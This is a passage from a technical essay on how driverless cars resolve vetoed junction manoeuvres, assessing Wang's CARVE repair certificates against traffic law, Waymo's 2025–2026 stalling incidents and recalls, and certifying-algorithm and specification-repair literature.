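In the junction example, the ego vehicle must start braking within 1.1 seconds to stop before the conflict area. Suppose the other driver brakes at 1.5 m/s² from the start. After one second, that car is travelling at 8.5 m/s with 30.75 m to go. Even if the driver then stops braking, the car will arrive 4.6 seconds after the start, which is just late enough. The ego vehicle can therefore detect the gap before its braking deadline and go.

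If the other driver takes a second to react, the ego vehicle has to brake and stops after about 2.9 seconds. If the other driver no longer slows down once the ego vehicle brakes, the other car is then just over 11 m from the conflict area. The ego vehicle would need 2.7 seconds to clear that area from a standstill, accelerating at 3 m/s², so the other car goes first. Monitoring keeps the ego vehicle safe, but the vehicle has to abandon the manoeuvre.

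In these two cases, the certificate may add little to existing methods. Once the other car has visibly slowed enough, an ordinary rule check with an updated forecast would also approve the crossing. If the ego vehicle commits before then, it is relying on slowing that hasn't happened yet, as a prediction-based planner does. Fail-safe trajectories already let a car keep approaching while it can still stop.

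The certificate is therefore useful only during the approach. It specifies how much slowing the ego vehicle should watch for and limits how much it may anticipate. It also contains a specific request, which is useful if it can be delivered to the other driver. These benefits are real but much smaller than a recovery rate of 97.88% suggests.

### What waiting costs on the road

The reason to accept any of this complexity is that needless vetoes cause serious problems. The best-documented example of driverless cars stalling at junctions comes from San Francisco, where a power cut on 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights.

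The cars belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. They are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers have to work out among themselves who goes next. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that these requests started to rise far above their usual volume at about 5 pm, and that some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped before the junction and others in the middle of it, where drivers had to swerve around them.

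Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The total also includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it doesn't measure how often the cars hesitated over right of way.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another incident delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency expects its records to miss many incidents because staff were busy with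 the emergency.

Waiting was safe for each car considered alone but became a hazard when many cars did it at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent. This is a reason to check where a car will stop before accepting "stop and wait" as a fallback. A car that stops inside a junction no longer depends on the driver it was negotiating with, but it may block an ambulance. The cost formula in CARVE covers only the ego vehicle and the road users who own a repair.

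However, the power cut is weak evidence for repair certificates. The cars were waiting for a remote worker, and none of these accounts mentions a failed gap check or a driver who needed to slow down. A certificate would not have shortened the queue for remote assistance. Waymo can now instead inform its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars at dark traffic lights need not contact remote assistance, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

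More recent incidents do not fill the gap. In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service after robotaxis again caused traffic jams, but these were due to flooding (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*).

There were also examples of the opposite error that month. Waymo recalled its software because of how it handled junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals and puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488. US regulators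 were also investigating why Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses.

The collision is closer to Wang's problem than the power cut is, because the car's permission to move depended on another person's behaviour and the car lost sight of that person. A certificate that depends on another driver needs a rule for losing sight of that driver, for instance when a lorry hides the slowing car just before the ego vehicle commits. The safe rule is to assume that a response has not happened if the ego vehicle can no longer see it.

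### Turning a request into a commitment

CARVE does not assume that the ego vehicle can communicate with anyone. Wang suggests that a request could be a radio message between vehicles, a notice on a display or just a hypothesis that the planner monitors. A radio message has the advantage that the other vehicle's software can reply before the vehicle slows down.

A protocol by Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller (2019), in *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems*, shows how such an exchange could work. Each lane leading into a junction has a priority matrix, a table that lists which other lanes a vehicle must ask before it makes each manoeuvre. A car on a priority road that wants to turn left, for example, has to ask oncoming traffic. The exchange then has three steps:

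1. The car sends a request to the vehicles with higher priority.
2. A vehicle that grants the request gives the car priority over itself and may not enter the junction.
3. After leaving the junction, the car sends a release message, and normal priorities apply again.

In an earlier version, a grant expired after a set time. If the car had stopped inside the junction, another vehicle could then have received permission to enter the junction while the car was still there. With an explicit release, the grant lasts as long as the car is in the junction. If the release message is lost, the vehicles that gave the grant use position data to work out when the junction is clear.

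At the example junction, a grant would commit the other car to slowing to 8.7 m/s and to stopping if the ego vehicle broke down in the conflict area. At 10 m/s, braking at 3 m/s², the other car needs 16.7 m to stop, so it can make this commitment during the next 2.3 seconds. The ego vehicle needs the answer within 1.1 seconds, before it has to brake. Two computers could agree in that time, even if the cars took another second to change speed visibly. If no answer came, the ego vehicle would brake as before.

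A grant is better support for a manoeuvre than a forecast or a certified request, because the other vehicle has agreed to it. The protocol also lets the ego vehicle ask a driver who has priority to give way, which CARVE forbids. But Casimiro and colleagues warn that malicious drivers could exploit the protocol. They tested it only in simulation, on left turns across a priority lane, and call the reduction in collisions and dangerous situations preliminary. The protocol also requires equipment in both vehicles, so until most cars have it, a driverless car will usually meet human drivers who receive no message.

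### A closed-loop test

Settling the dispute requires a test in which other drivers react to what the ego vehicle does. Wang leaves this test to future work and names CARLA and CommonRoad as possible simulators for it.

A fair test would start from vetoes in ordinary traffic, whether or not people later resolved them. It would compare at least three systems built on the same planner: ego-only repair with fail-safe trajectories, the same system with CARVE's requests added, and interaction-aware repair. In the interaction-aware method's own demonstrations, the simulated drivers followed the same model that the method uses for its predictions. The test should use a different driver model, and some drivers should ignore requests, react late or speed up.

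The most informative variable would be the share of drivers who comply. If Wang is right, lowering that share from 100% to zero should make the car with certificates wait more often without causing more collisions. If collisions rise, monitoring cannot replace a fallback. The prediction-based system should do well while its forecasts are accurate, and the test would show how quickly it becomes unsafe when they are not.

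Researchers would also have to record how hard other drivers braked, how long traffic behind the ego vehicle waited, and whether the ego vehicle could still stop each time it committed. They would need many runs, because if a system caused a collision in one crossing in a thousand, it would take about 3,000 crossings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Comparing the first two systems would show whether the certificates are worth having. If the car with certificates crosses no sooner than the one with only fail-safe trajectories, the requests add nothing over careful waiting. If it crosses sooner, the next step would be to repeat the test with people in a driving simulator, because designers choose how often simulated drivers yield.

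## Which drivers may be asked to give way?

CARVE scales its requests by right-of-way status, with a factor of 0 for a driver with priority, 0.5 for an equal and 0.8 for one who must yield. Wang did not fit these factors to data and describes them as an ordering of duties, so traffic law is the natural place to look for support. The law is more lenient than Wang about slight slowing by priority drivers, but stricter about relying on that slowing.

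### What a driver with priority has to tolerate

The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty signed in Vienna, requires its member states to keep their traffic rules in line with its own. It defines giving way as not going ahead if doing so might force other drivers to change direction or speed "abruptly", so a driver can give way correctly and still make another driver slow down gently.

Germany's road traffic regulations, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), use a different test. Under section 8(2), a driver without priority may proceed only if they can see that the driver with priority will be neither endangered nor substantially hindered (*wesentlich behindert*). The word "substantially" seems deliberate, because the same regulations are looser or stricter elsewhere:

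| Manoeuvre | Who is protected | What the driver must avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling out to overtake | Drivers behind | Endangering them |
| Entering a junction without priority | Drivers with priority | Endangering or substantially hindering them |
| Overtaking on a two-way road | Oncoming drivers | Hindering them at all |

In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues worked with lawyers on the overtaking rule and concluded that a driver may pull out even if a driver behind then has to slow down, as long as the driver behind can do so safely.

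The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, part of the official British guide for road users, has no such qualification for junctions. At a give-way line, drivers must give way to traffic on the main road and should not cross until the gap is large enough to cross safely. They have to judge for themselves whether a gap is still safe if someone on the main road has to slow down. The overtaking rules are more explicit and advise against overtaking when it would force another road user to slow down.

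Under California's Vehicle Code, a driver at a stop sign must yield to approaching traffic that is close enough to be an immediate hazard. Once that driver has yielded and moves off, other approaching drivers must yield in turn. At an all-way stop, drivers yield to a vehicle already in the intersection, and if two vehicles enter at the same time, the one on the left yields.

Suppose the car 40 m away at the example junction has priority. To restore the one-second gap, it has to arrive 0.6 seconds later. Its driver could manage this by braking at about 0.57 m/s² all the way, which would slow the car from 10 to 7.4 m/s. That is hardly abrupt and probably not a substantial hindrance, although neither the treaty nor the German regulations give a figure. CARVE would still not request this braking.

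### Relying on a driver who has not agreed

This doesn't mean that the ego vehicle may enter the junction and count on the other driver to slow down. If that driver doesn't react, the other car will be only 4 m from the conflict area when the ego vehicle leaves it. The driver may well brake hard before then. The Vienna definition covers what the manoeuvre *might* compel other drivers to do, so the possibility of hard braking counts against the crossing.

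German law also requires a driver who must give way to show in good time, especially by approaching at a moderate speed, that they will wait. An ego vehicle that keeps approaching at 7 m/s to see whether the other car slows down may give the opposite impression. Any planner that keeps going for as long as it can still stop has this problem, including one with a fail-safe trajectory, because its ability to stop does not show other drivers that it will.

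Under section 11(3), the most relevant provision, drivers with priority must give it up if the traffic situation requires, but others may rely on a driver doing so only if they have reached an understanding with that driver. Wang allows a request to be just a hypothesis that the planner monitors, but a hypothesis cannot produce an understanding, because the other driver knows nothing about it. The protocol of Casimiro and colleagues comes much closer to such an understanding, because the other vehicle grants the request before the car proceeds.

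A driverless car also has few ways to ask a human driver to give way. The German regulations as amended in January 2026, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, allow horn and light signals only for overtaking outside built-up areas or when a driver sees danger to themselves or others. They therefore don't allow a car to flash its headlights in town just to ask for a gap.

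Even a clear waiver has a narrow effect. Austria's supreme court held that a driver who has been waved through must still watch the rest of the traffic (OGH, 1964) and that one driver's waiver does not affect anyone else's priority (OGH, 1972). CARVE is consistent with these rulings because it recomputes every hard-rule margin before accepting a repair, so it rejects a repair in which one car is asked to give way but a conflict with another remains.

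### The same tolerance in formal rules

IN4, the formal version of the German priority rule, does not count braking gentler than 1 m/s². A priority driver who braked at 0.6 m/s² from the start would arrive after 4.65 seconds, leaving a gap of 1.05 seconds, and the crossing would satisfy the formula. IN4 therefore allows a little slowing by priority drivers, which fits "substantially hindered" better than a budget of zero does. But engineers can change the threshold, and a court might set a different one.

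Recorded traffic gives only weak guidance on where to put it. Almost all drivers in the traffic that Maierhofer and colleagues studied obeyed the priority rule, but the formula ignores earlier or gentler braking. The high compliance rate therefore doesn't show how often priority drivers ease off to let someone through, which is the behaviour that matters most for a request.

Other formalisations lose the distinction entirely. The overtaking rule forbids endangering the drivers behind and separately forbids obstructing the driver being overtaken, but Rizaldi and colleagues translate both into keeping a safe distance from the vehicle behind. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) translates three British junction rules. At a stop sign, the vehicle must wait for a safe gap that already exists, not one that another driver has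 yet to open, and the gap must last until the vehicle enters.

In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) define the required gap as free space on the junction at least as long as a quantity called size_A. They leave its value open because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. That value alone determines whether a priority driver may have to slow down.

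### For and against a budget of zero

The best reason for Wang's zero is that a program can check it. A program can't check whether a hindrance is substantial until someone defines the word as a number, and courts may not agree on one. Zero also protects priority drivers from constant small impositions. One impatient person who occasionally pushes in is a nuisance, but a fleet that did so at every junction would make priority less useful. The Highway Code treats pressure as a fault in itself, at least towards pedestrians, whom drivers should not harass by revving the engine or edging forward.

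Liability is another reason not to plan on priority drivers giving way. If one hit the ego vehicle, the certificate would be awkward evidence for the manufacturer, because it would show that the car had relied on a concession the driver never agreed to make.

However, a strict zero can prevent a car from doing what the law expects. At a junction without signs, four cars may arrive together, one on each road, all going straight on. Each has to yield to the car on its right, so none may go until one driver gives up priority. The ego vehicle would have to ask the driver on its right to give way, which CARVE forbids.

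Merging is a similar case. When a lane ends in Germany, drivers in the continuing lane have to let the blocked cars in one at a time. If the map labels those drivers as having priority, CARVE can't request the gap they are legally obliged to leave. Section 11(3) also requires priority drivers to hold back when the situation demands it, for instance if the ego vehicle is already stuck in the junction. RSS includes the same duty in its principle that right of way is "given, not taken".

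Zero is therefore a good limit on how much the ego vehicle's manoeuvre may slow another driver who has not agreed to it, but it is too strict once that driver has agreed. A designer could keep the limit and let a confirmed waiver change that driver's status from "priority" to "has to yield". The gap rule could allow slight slowing, as in IN4, instead of treating it as a request.

### Drivers who already have to yield

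If the other driver has to yield, the ego vehicle is requesting only what the law already requires. Courts allow drivers to expect lawful behaviour to some extent. In OGH (1991), the Austrian court held that even a driver who must give way may assume that an approaching car still out of sight is obeying the speed limit and can stop within the distance its driver can see. Set-based prediction relies on the same kind of expectation. If it also included the duty to yield, it would accept the original crossing without a request.

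CARVE is less demanding than the law in one respect. By law, a driver who has to yield must stop if necessary, but with a factor of 0.8, CARVE can request that a driver lose at most four fifths of their speed.

A certificate can still help the ego vehicle decide when to stop expecting compliance. In the example, the ego vehicle has 1.1 seconds to decide, and a driver who has to yield could still stop in time after that. If the other car is holding a constant speed when the 1.1 seconds run out, that doesn't prove its driver means to break the law. The ego vehicle needs a figure to compare with what it sees, and the certificate supplies one. "Monitored duty" would be a clearer term than "request", which suggests that the other driver is free to refuse.

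Asking a driver with equal priority to give way raises a different problem, because Section 1(2) of the German regulations forbids hindering others more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. In 204 of Wang's episodes, the ego vehicle could have made the whole repair alone, but CARVE still assigned at least part of it to another driver. Unless those drivers had to yield anyway, the hindrance seems to have been avoidable.

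### Where the labels came from

All of this assumes that the software knows who has priority. Wang reports where the right-of-way labels for the 589 recorded episodes came from:

| Source of the label | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Explicit right-of-way information in the map | 1 |
| Partial right-of-way information in the map | 43 |
| Map data identifying an all-way stop | 143 |
| Inferred from geometry and arrival | 198 |
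| Inferred from geometry as equal | 204 |

Software inferred the label from geometry in 402 episodes, or 68% of the total. Wang discloses this and does not present the inferred labels as legal facts.

An all-way stop sign doesn't settle who goes first either, because that depends on who is already in the intersection and who is on the right. CARVE's envelope also works poorly at these junctions. It limits a request to a fraction of the other car's current speed, so the limit is zero for a car stopped at the line, whether or not its driver must give way. Drivers at an all-way stop usually show courtesy by staying stopped for another two seconds, which the envelope cannot measure.

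The "equal" label is the most doubtful. When two cars approach a junction from different roads, the law usually gives one of them priority. The *Convention on Road Traffic* gives it to the car from the right in countries that drive on the right, unless another rule applies. Some ties are real, such as when two oncoming cars both want to turn left, but in many cases "equal" may only mean that the map doesn't show who has priority. A factor of 0.5 is then a risky default, because the ego vehicle may expect a driver with priority to give way when that driver has good reason to keep going. Wrongly treating the other driver as having priority only makes the ego vehicle wait unnecessarily.

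At the example junction, a give-way sign missing from the map could cause a priority driver to be labelled as an equal. CARVE's limit would then rise from 0 to 5 m/s, and it could certify a request for 1.3 m/s. The theorem that no certificate contains a request to a priority agent would still hold, because it covers only agents labelled as having priority. Similarly, Wang's score of 589 out of 589 for respecting right of way shows only that the program followed its labels, which may have been wrong. If 5% of the 402 inferred labels had wrongly demoted a priority driver, up to about 20 episodes could contain a request that CARVE is supposed to forbid. When Wang removed the right-of-way factor altogether, 14 episodes contained such a request.

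That figure of 14 is surprisingly low. Wang's fallback rate for the version without the factor, 35.82%, fits 211 out of 589, which would mean that all 589 certificates involved another road user. Yet only 14 of them required anything of a priority agent. In 542 episodes the conflict involved just one other road user, so at least 528 of those road users must have had a label other than "priority". Either the ego vehicle nearly always had an equal or better claim, or the labels understate how often it didn't. In both cases the recordings hardly test the zero budget, and we can't use them to tell how many lawful crossings it would prevent for a car that often has to enter from a side road.

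### Responsibility weights and blame

Besides capping requests, CARVE uses right-of-way status to divide the yielding among drivers. Its cost formula includes responsibility weights that are higher for drivers with less duty to yield, but Wang's paper doesn't give their values.

Suppose two cars conflict with the ego vehicle, slowing either one has the same effect, and the repair needs a total reduction of 2 m/s. One driver has to yield and has a weight of 1, while the other has equal priority and a weight of 2. The weighted total is 2 if the first driver takes the whole reduction, 3 if they split it evenly, and 4 if the second takes it all. The exact search picks the lowest total, so it slows only the first driver. If it had picked the second, moving the reduction to the first would have lowered the total, so that choice could not have been the lowest. Wang uses this swap to prove blame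 consistency, the property that a driver with less duty to yield never has to slow down more than one with greater duty.

The proof assumes that one driver's change can replace another's and that the driver who has to yield can make the whole change. If that driver is moving at only 2 m/s, they can contribute at most 1.6 m/s, and somebody else has to contribute the rest. The result depends only on the order of the weights, so weights of 1 and 1.01 would give the same result as 1 and 2. The comparison covers only other road users, so a certificate can be blame-consistent even if the ego vehicle does nothing and another driver makes the whole change.

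The recorded traffic yielded only 24 comparisons, so it tests this property very little. Even if they were a random sample, CARVE's perfect score on them would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. The 2,304 synthetic comparisons, from 648 scenes, test the code well, but Wang built those scenes around drivers with different duties and doesn't present them as evidence about real traffic.

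In Wang's pseudocode, the faster, greedy search picks the option with the largest gain in margin per unit of effort, a ratio that oddly leaves out the responsibility weight. If the program follows the pseudocode literally, the greedy search won't favour the driver with the greater duty when both are equally effective. Wang proves blame consistency only for the exact search, which is another reason to use the exact search on the road.

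### What would justify 0.5 or 0.8

Wang tested other values for the factors, mainly to see how many vetoes CARVE would recover. With the standard factors, 66.2% of drivers' measured responses stayed within the limit. This share fell to 48.57% with stricter factors and rose to 79.34% with more generous ones. Without any factor it was 83.36%, which is oddly low, because the limit in town is then usually the car's entire speed at the time of the veto, and a driver cannot lose more than that without speeding up first. Some drivers may have sped up, or Wang may have assumed quite weak braking. Either way, these percentages are a poor basis for choosing a factor.

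Anyone collecting better data would first need to decide what to measure. The table lists different ways the car at the junction could arrive 0.6 seconds late, with the smallest factor that would allow each.

| How the other driver slows | Speed lost | Smallest factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 1.3 m/s | 0.13 |
| At 3 m/s², then steady | 1.4 m/s | 0.14 |
| At 1 m/s², then steady | 1.6 m/s | 0.16 |
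| At 0.57 m/s² all the way | 2.6 m/s | 0.26 |

The gentlest response needs the largest factor, so a limit on lost speed fits poorly with the Vienna definition, which concerns abrupt changes. Limits on braking and delay would be closer to the law and easier to justify with evidence.

Some of that evidence may already exist in court files. Lawyers could collect German decisions on what counts as substantial hindrance and, where an expert had reconstructed the accident, record how hard the priority driver had to brake. The lowest values at which courts found a breach would suggest an upper limit on how hard priority drivers may be made to brake. But such cases mostly reach court after a collision, so they would provide little evidence about minor impositions.

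For drivers with equal duties, a survey would be more useful. Researchers could put people in a driving simulator, have another car enter ahead of them at different distances, and ask after each crossing whether the braking was acceptable. They could then set the limit at the level that, say, 95% of people accept. They would have to repeat the study in each country, and with drivers who know the other car is driverless, because people may be less willing to make room for it.

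## What makes the account of a blocked manoeuvre checkable?

Even if regulators had settled how much a car may require of each driver, an accident investigator would still need to confirm that a particular car had kept to those limits, preferably without relying on the manufacturer's word. Most checkers record too little for this, mainly because they were designed for a much narrower task.

### A veto takes one test, a remedy takes a search

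In the junction example, a checker vetoes the crossing by evaluating one rule on one trajectory and finding that it falls 0.6 seconds short of what the rule requires. This takes the trajectory, a forecast and the rule, but no information about what else either car could do.

Software finds a remedy by trying out changes, so somebody has to list beforehand which changes it may try, with an owner and a limit for each. Otherwise the search can return answers that are arithmetically correct but that no driver can act on, such as that the crossing would be admissible if the other car were 6 m farther away, if the ego vehicle had set off 0.6 seconds earlier, or if the rule required only 0.4 seconds.

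Most checkers have no list of alternative actions. A rule gate assumes nothing about the planner's options, which is why it works with any planner. A shield has a short list of actions for the ego vehicle, so it can at least return "brake". Adding other drivers' actions to the list means deciding what the car may require of them, which is partly a legal question that engineers can't settle alone.

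That seems to be the main reason checkers reject manoeuvres without producing an explanation. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since the greedy search in CARVE takes about two milliseconds for a few cars.

### Results that come with a witness

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys a general method for making a program's results checkable. Given an input *x*, a certifying program returns a witness *w* along with the usual output *y*. A separate checker accepts *x*, *y* and *w* only if *w* proves that *y* is the correct output for *x*.

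Their first example asks whether the points of a network can be given two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. If they can, the witness is the colouring. If they can't, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, because the colours would have to alternate around the loop and can't. Anyone can check either witness by hand, without knowing how the program found the loop or why every network that fails the test contains one.

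McConnell and colleagues add that, besides having a simple checker, the user must understand why the witness proves the result. They know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. They also prove that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can certify its results, in a weak sense, with little loss of speed. The difficulty is therefore finding a natural witness. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) uses proof software to verify the checkers themselves.

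Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), applied a similar idea to programs from untrusted suppliers. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The recipient checks the proof before running the program. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it passes, the program still obeys the policy. The recipient has to trust only the proof checker and the policy.

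In CARVE, the designer, who is also the party at risk, declares the rules, margins and limits, and the certificate proves that the manoeuvre satisfies them. A manufacturer that used it this way would mostly be proving that it follows its own rules. The certificate would be worth much more if a road authority had published the one-second gap and the limits on requests.

Timing is also harder on the road because a manoeuvre certificate covers one scene and may expire within about a second, whereas the recipient in Necula's proof-carrying code checks a program once and can run it many times.

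### Certifying a yes is easier than certifying a no

An accepted repair is its own witness, because a checker only has to recompute the margins with the repair applied, regardless of how the software found it.

A refusal is different because it amounts to a claim that no combination on the list works. A checker can retry all twelve combinations in the small junction lattice, but ten owners with four options each produce more than a million.

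Wang calls a refusal "over-budget" if a repair would work without the limits, and "non-repairable" otherwise. All eight refusals in the main replay were over-budget. These labels are more informative than a plain veto, but the six fields of a certificate include no evidence that every permitted repair fails. The greedy search can't supply that evidence because it doesn't examine every repair. CARVE therefore explains the manoeuvres it accepts much better than the ones it still blocks.

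The claim that a repair has the lowest cost is similar, although a partial witness is available. Wang's exact search estimates the remaining cost by ranking the options by cost per second gained and pretending that it can use fractions of them. Suppose the other driver's weight is 2. Apart from stopping, which has a cost of 7, the best value comes from slowing the other car by 3 m/s, which gains 1.71 seconds for a cost of 6, or about 3.51 per second. Any repair has to gain 0.6 seconds, so it must cost at least

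0.6 × 3.51 ≈ 2.1.

A checker can confirm this with five divisions. The best repair on the grid has a cost of 2.8, and the bound proves that no other repair improves on it by more than 0.7, though not that it is optimal. McConnell and colleagues point out that a class of optimisation methods certifies its results with such bounds. CARVE already computes the bound and could add it to the record.

Trajectory repair has the same weakness. The final recheck by Lin and colleagues makes an acceptance reliable. But when the solver runs out of proposals, the software reports that no repair exists, which can be wrong because the search misses some valid repairs.

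### Five outputs at one junction

For the example junction, the table shows what each method would give an outsider to check, assuming the other driver has an equal duty to give way.

| | Rulebook | Shield | Reachability and repair | Prediction-based planner | Repair certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violated rule | Gap, by 0.6 s | Often not recorded | Gap, from 3.0 s onwards | None, if the predicted slowing is enough | Gap, by 0.6 s |
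| Remedy | Best-ranked option, such as speeding up | Brake | New trajectory for the ego vehicle | Cross while the other car slows | Other car slows by 2 m/s |
| Owner of the change | Not recorded | Ego vehicle | Ego vehicle | Other driver, but only implicitly | Other driver |
| Bound | Only if a rule sets one | Ego vehicle's physical limits | Ego vehicle's physical limits | Required probability, such as 85% | 5 m/s |
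| Fallback | Not recorded | Braking | Fail-safe stop | A braking branch, if the planner has one | Stop, braking within 1.1 s |
| What an outsider must trust | Scores, ranking and forecast | Model of the surroundings | Rule formula, forecast and vehicle model | Response model and its calibration | Scene data, right-of-way label, limits and forecast |

The last row shows that no method avoids assumptions about the other car, not even the repair certificate.

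The shield outputs only one word, but its winning region is a good witness that braking is safe. A program can check the region by confirming that every state in it is safe and that, for every move by the other car, the ego vehicle has an action that keeps the state in the region. For the crossing shield, with 1.1 million states, three moves for the other car and three actions for the ego vehicle, this takes at most about 10 million tests and doesn't require repeating the original computation. The check doesn't show what would have made the crossing safe.

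### Does trajectory repair really provide no certificate?

Wang compares five families of methods on whether they provide a certificate, bound their requests, account for right of way, avoid predictions and assign blame. CARVE does all five. Wang credits hard rule gates with accounting for right of way and avoiding predictions, and shields with avoiding predictions and providing a partial certificate. Trajectory repair gets credit only for avoiding predictions, and interaction prediction gets none.

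The trajectory-repair method by Lin and colleagues returns a trajectory that has passed the rule monitor. Anyone with the same monitor, map and forecast can repeat that test without trusting the solver, the reachable sets or the optimiser. By the standard of McConnell and colleagues, the trajectory is a witness that a compliant repair exists. It is at least as much of a certificate as the shield's braking command.

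Wang's table doesn't credit the method with handling right of way, which is harder to defend because the method enforces the German priority rule. The table makes sense if "certificate" means a record of who may be asked to do what, but Wang explains only the heading "bounded".

Lin and colleagues' claim that their solver gives "interpretable outputs" is also fairly modest. They contrast the solver with a planner that samples trajectories. When that planner fails, nobody can tell whether no solution exists or the planner missed one, whereas the solver's propositions show how the search ended. An engineer can follow these propositions, but they have no owners or limits. They show how the ego vehicle's plan should change, but not why the software left the other driver out.

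Rulebook controllers can also leave an audit trail. The W-SQP controller by Hajieghrary and colleagues logs how far each motion exceeds each of its constraints, which is useful evidence of what the controller relaxed. But the constraints simplify the rules. For example, the controller measures following distance between vehicle centres in every direction. At 15 m/s, any tracked vehicle within 22.5 m counts, so a car 20 m behind can produce an entry for insufficient headway even when the road ahead is empty.

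The log also can't show whether the car complied by design or by chance with 12 of the 25 rules used to score the drives, because these rules have no terms of their own in the controller. They include the rules on stop signs, yielding at crosswalks and yielding to traffic with priority. A log like this can still help an investigator, though Wang is right that rulebooks provide no repair certificate.

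For each violation, the MakSafe checker by Labzhaniia and colleagues returns the other vehicle involved, the ego vehicle's sequence of actions and a time, which together give a checkable reason. MakSafe tests each available action separately, so it also identifies a remedy whenever one of the other actions passes.

### Tools that find a reason and tools that find a remedy

Robotics researchers have worked on a related problem, in which a robot can't carry out the task its user specified. In its review of this work, *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (Pacheck and Kress-Gazit, 2022) separates tools that help the user find the fault from tools that repair it. The same distinction is useful for blocked manoeuvres.

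A minimal conflict set only provides a reason. It is a set of conditions that can't all hold together, although they can if any one of them is dropped. At the junction, one such set is:

- The ego vehicle leaves the conflict area after 3.6 seconds.
- The other car keeps its speed of 10 m/s.
- The gap is at least 1.0 second.

This shows where a change could help, and a checker can confirm it quickly. But it doesn't show how large the change must be or who should make it. It also treats the safety rule as one more condition that somebody could drop.

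Contrastive explanations, which answer "why this and not that?", also usually give reasons. For example, the ego vehicle waited instead of crossing because crossing would have left a gap of 0.4 seconds, and the rule requires 1.0. Such an explanation becomes a remedy only if somebody finds an alternative that a driver could carry out and the rules allow, such as crossing after the other car slows by 2 m/s.

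Methods that revise a specification can go further. They differ in what they change, and the first option is to change the task. In an example from *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014), a robot has to visit three areas and then return to its starting area without crossing the first area again. At high speed the robot follows its path less precisely, so the planner enlarges the areas it must avoid, and no route is left. Ordinary planners of this type report only that the task is impossible.

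In 2011, Fainekos took the first steps towards explaining why planning fails and what the robot could do instead. Kim and colleagues define the second problem as finding the achievable task closest to the original. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, but their faster approximate method found the best answer in most tests.

Specification revision replaces an unachievable task with the closest achievable one, which at the junction might be to cross with a gap of 0.4 seconds. A user can accept a changed task from a delivery robot, but a car shouldn't relax a traffic rule because its plan would break it. Lin and colleagues leave specification revision out of their literature review because the formal traffic rules stay fixed while the car drives.

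The second option is to assume more about the surroundings. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, start with the reason the system cannot meet its specification. This reason is a counter-strategy, a plan by which the surroundings can force a violation whatever the system does. Their algorithm looks for an assumption that rules out the counter-strategy, adds it, and repeats until the system can meet its specification. Any solution it finds is valid, but it may stop at a preset search depth without finding one.

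The crossing shield could use this method. Its counter-strategy at the junction is that the other car accelerates at 2 m/s². If that car accelerated at no more than about 0.58 m/s², it would arrive after 3.62 seconds, and the ego vehicle could accelerate across with a second to spare. This remedy is precise and easy to check, but it depends on the other driver holding back, and the algorithm would add the same assumption whether or not that driver had priority. CARVE's cooperation envelope provides the limit that this method lacks.

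Pacheck and Kress-Gazit choose the third option, changing the robot's own skills. One part of their software proposes a change in logical terms, and another tries to turn it into a physical motion. If the robot can't perform the motion, the software adds the failure as a new constraint and continues searching. They demonstrated this on two robots, a Baxter and a Clearpath Jackal. Like trajectory repair, the loop changes only the machine's own behaviour. Users can specify what may change, so they supply part of the list that an ordinary veto lacks.

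A language model can also generate the account. In the system Manas and colleagues describe, it uses the relevant traffic laws to generate advice for the planner and an explanation of the decision in ordinary language, such as why the car should stop for a school bus with flashing lights. This explanation is much easier to read than a list of propositions, but an outsider can't recompute it, and even if it is fluent, it may not match the calculation that led to the decision.

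### What no certificate covers

A witness proves that an output is correct for a given input, so it offers no protection if the input is wrong. In the certificate where the other car slows from 10 to 8 m/s, the gap rule has a margin of 0.4 seconds. If the car was really 36 m away instead of 40, it would arrive after 4.5 seconds and the margin would be −0.1 seconds, even though the calculation in the certificate would still be correct.

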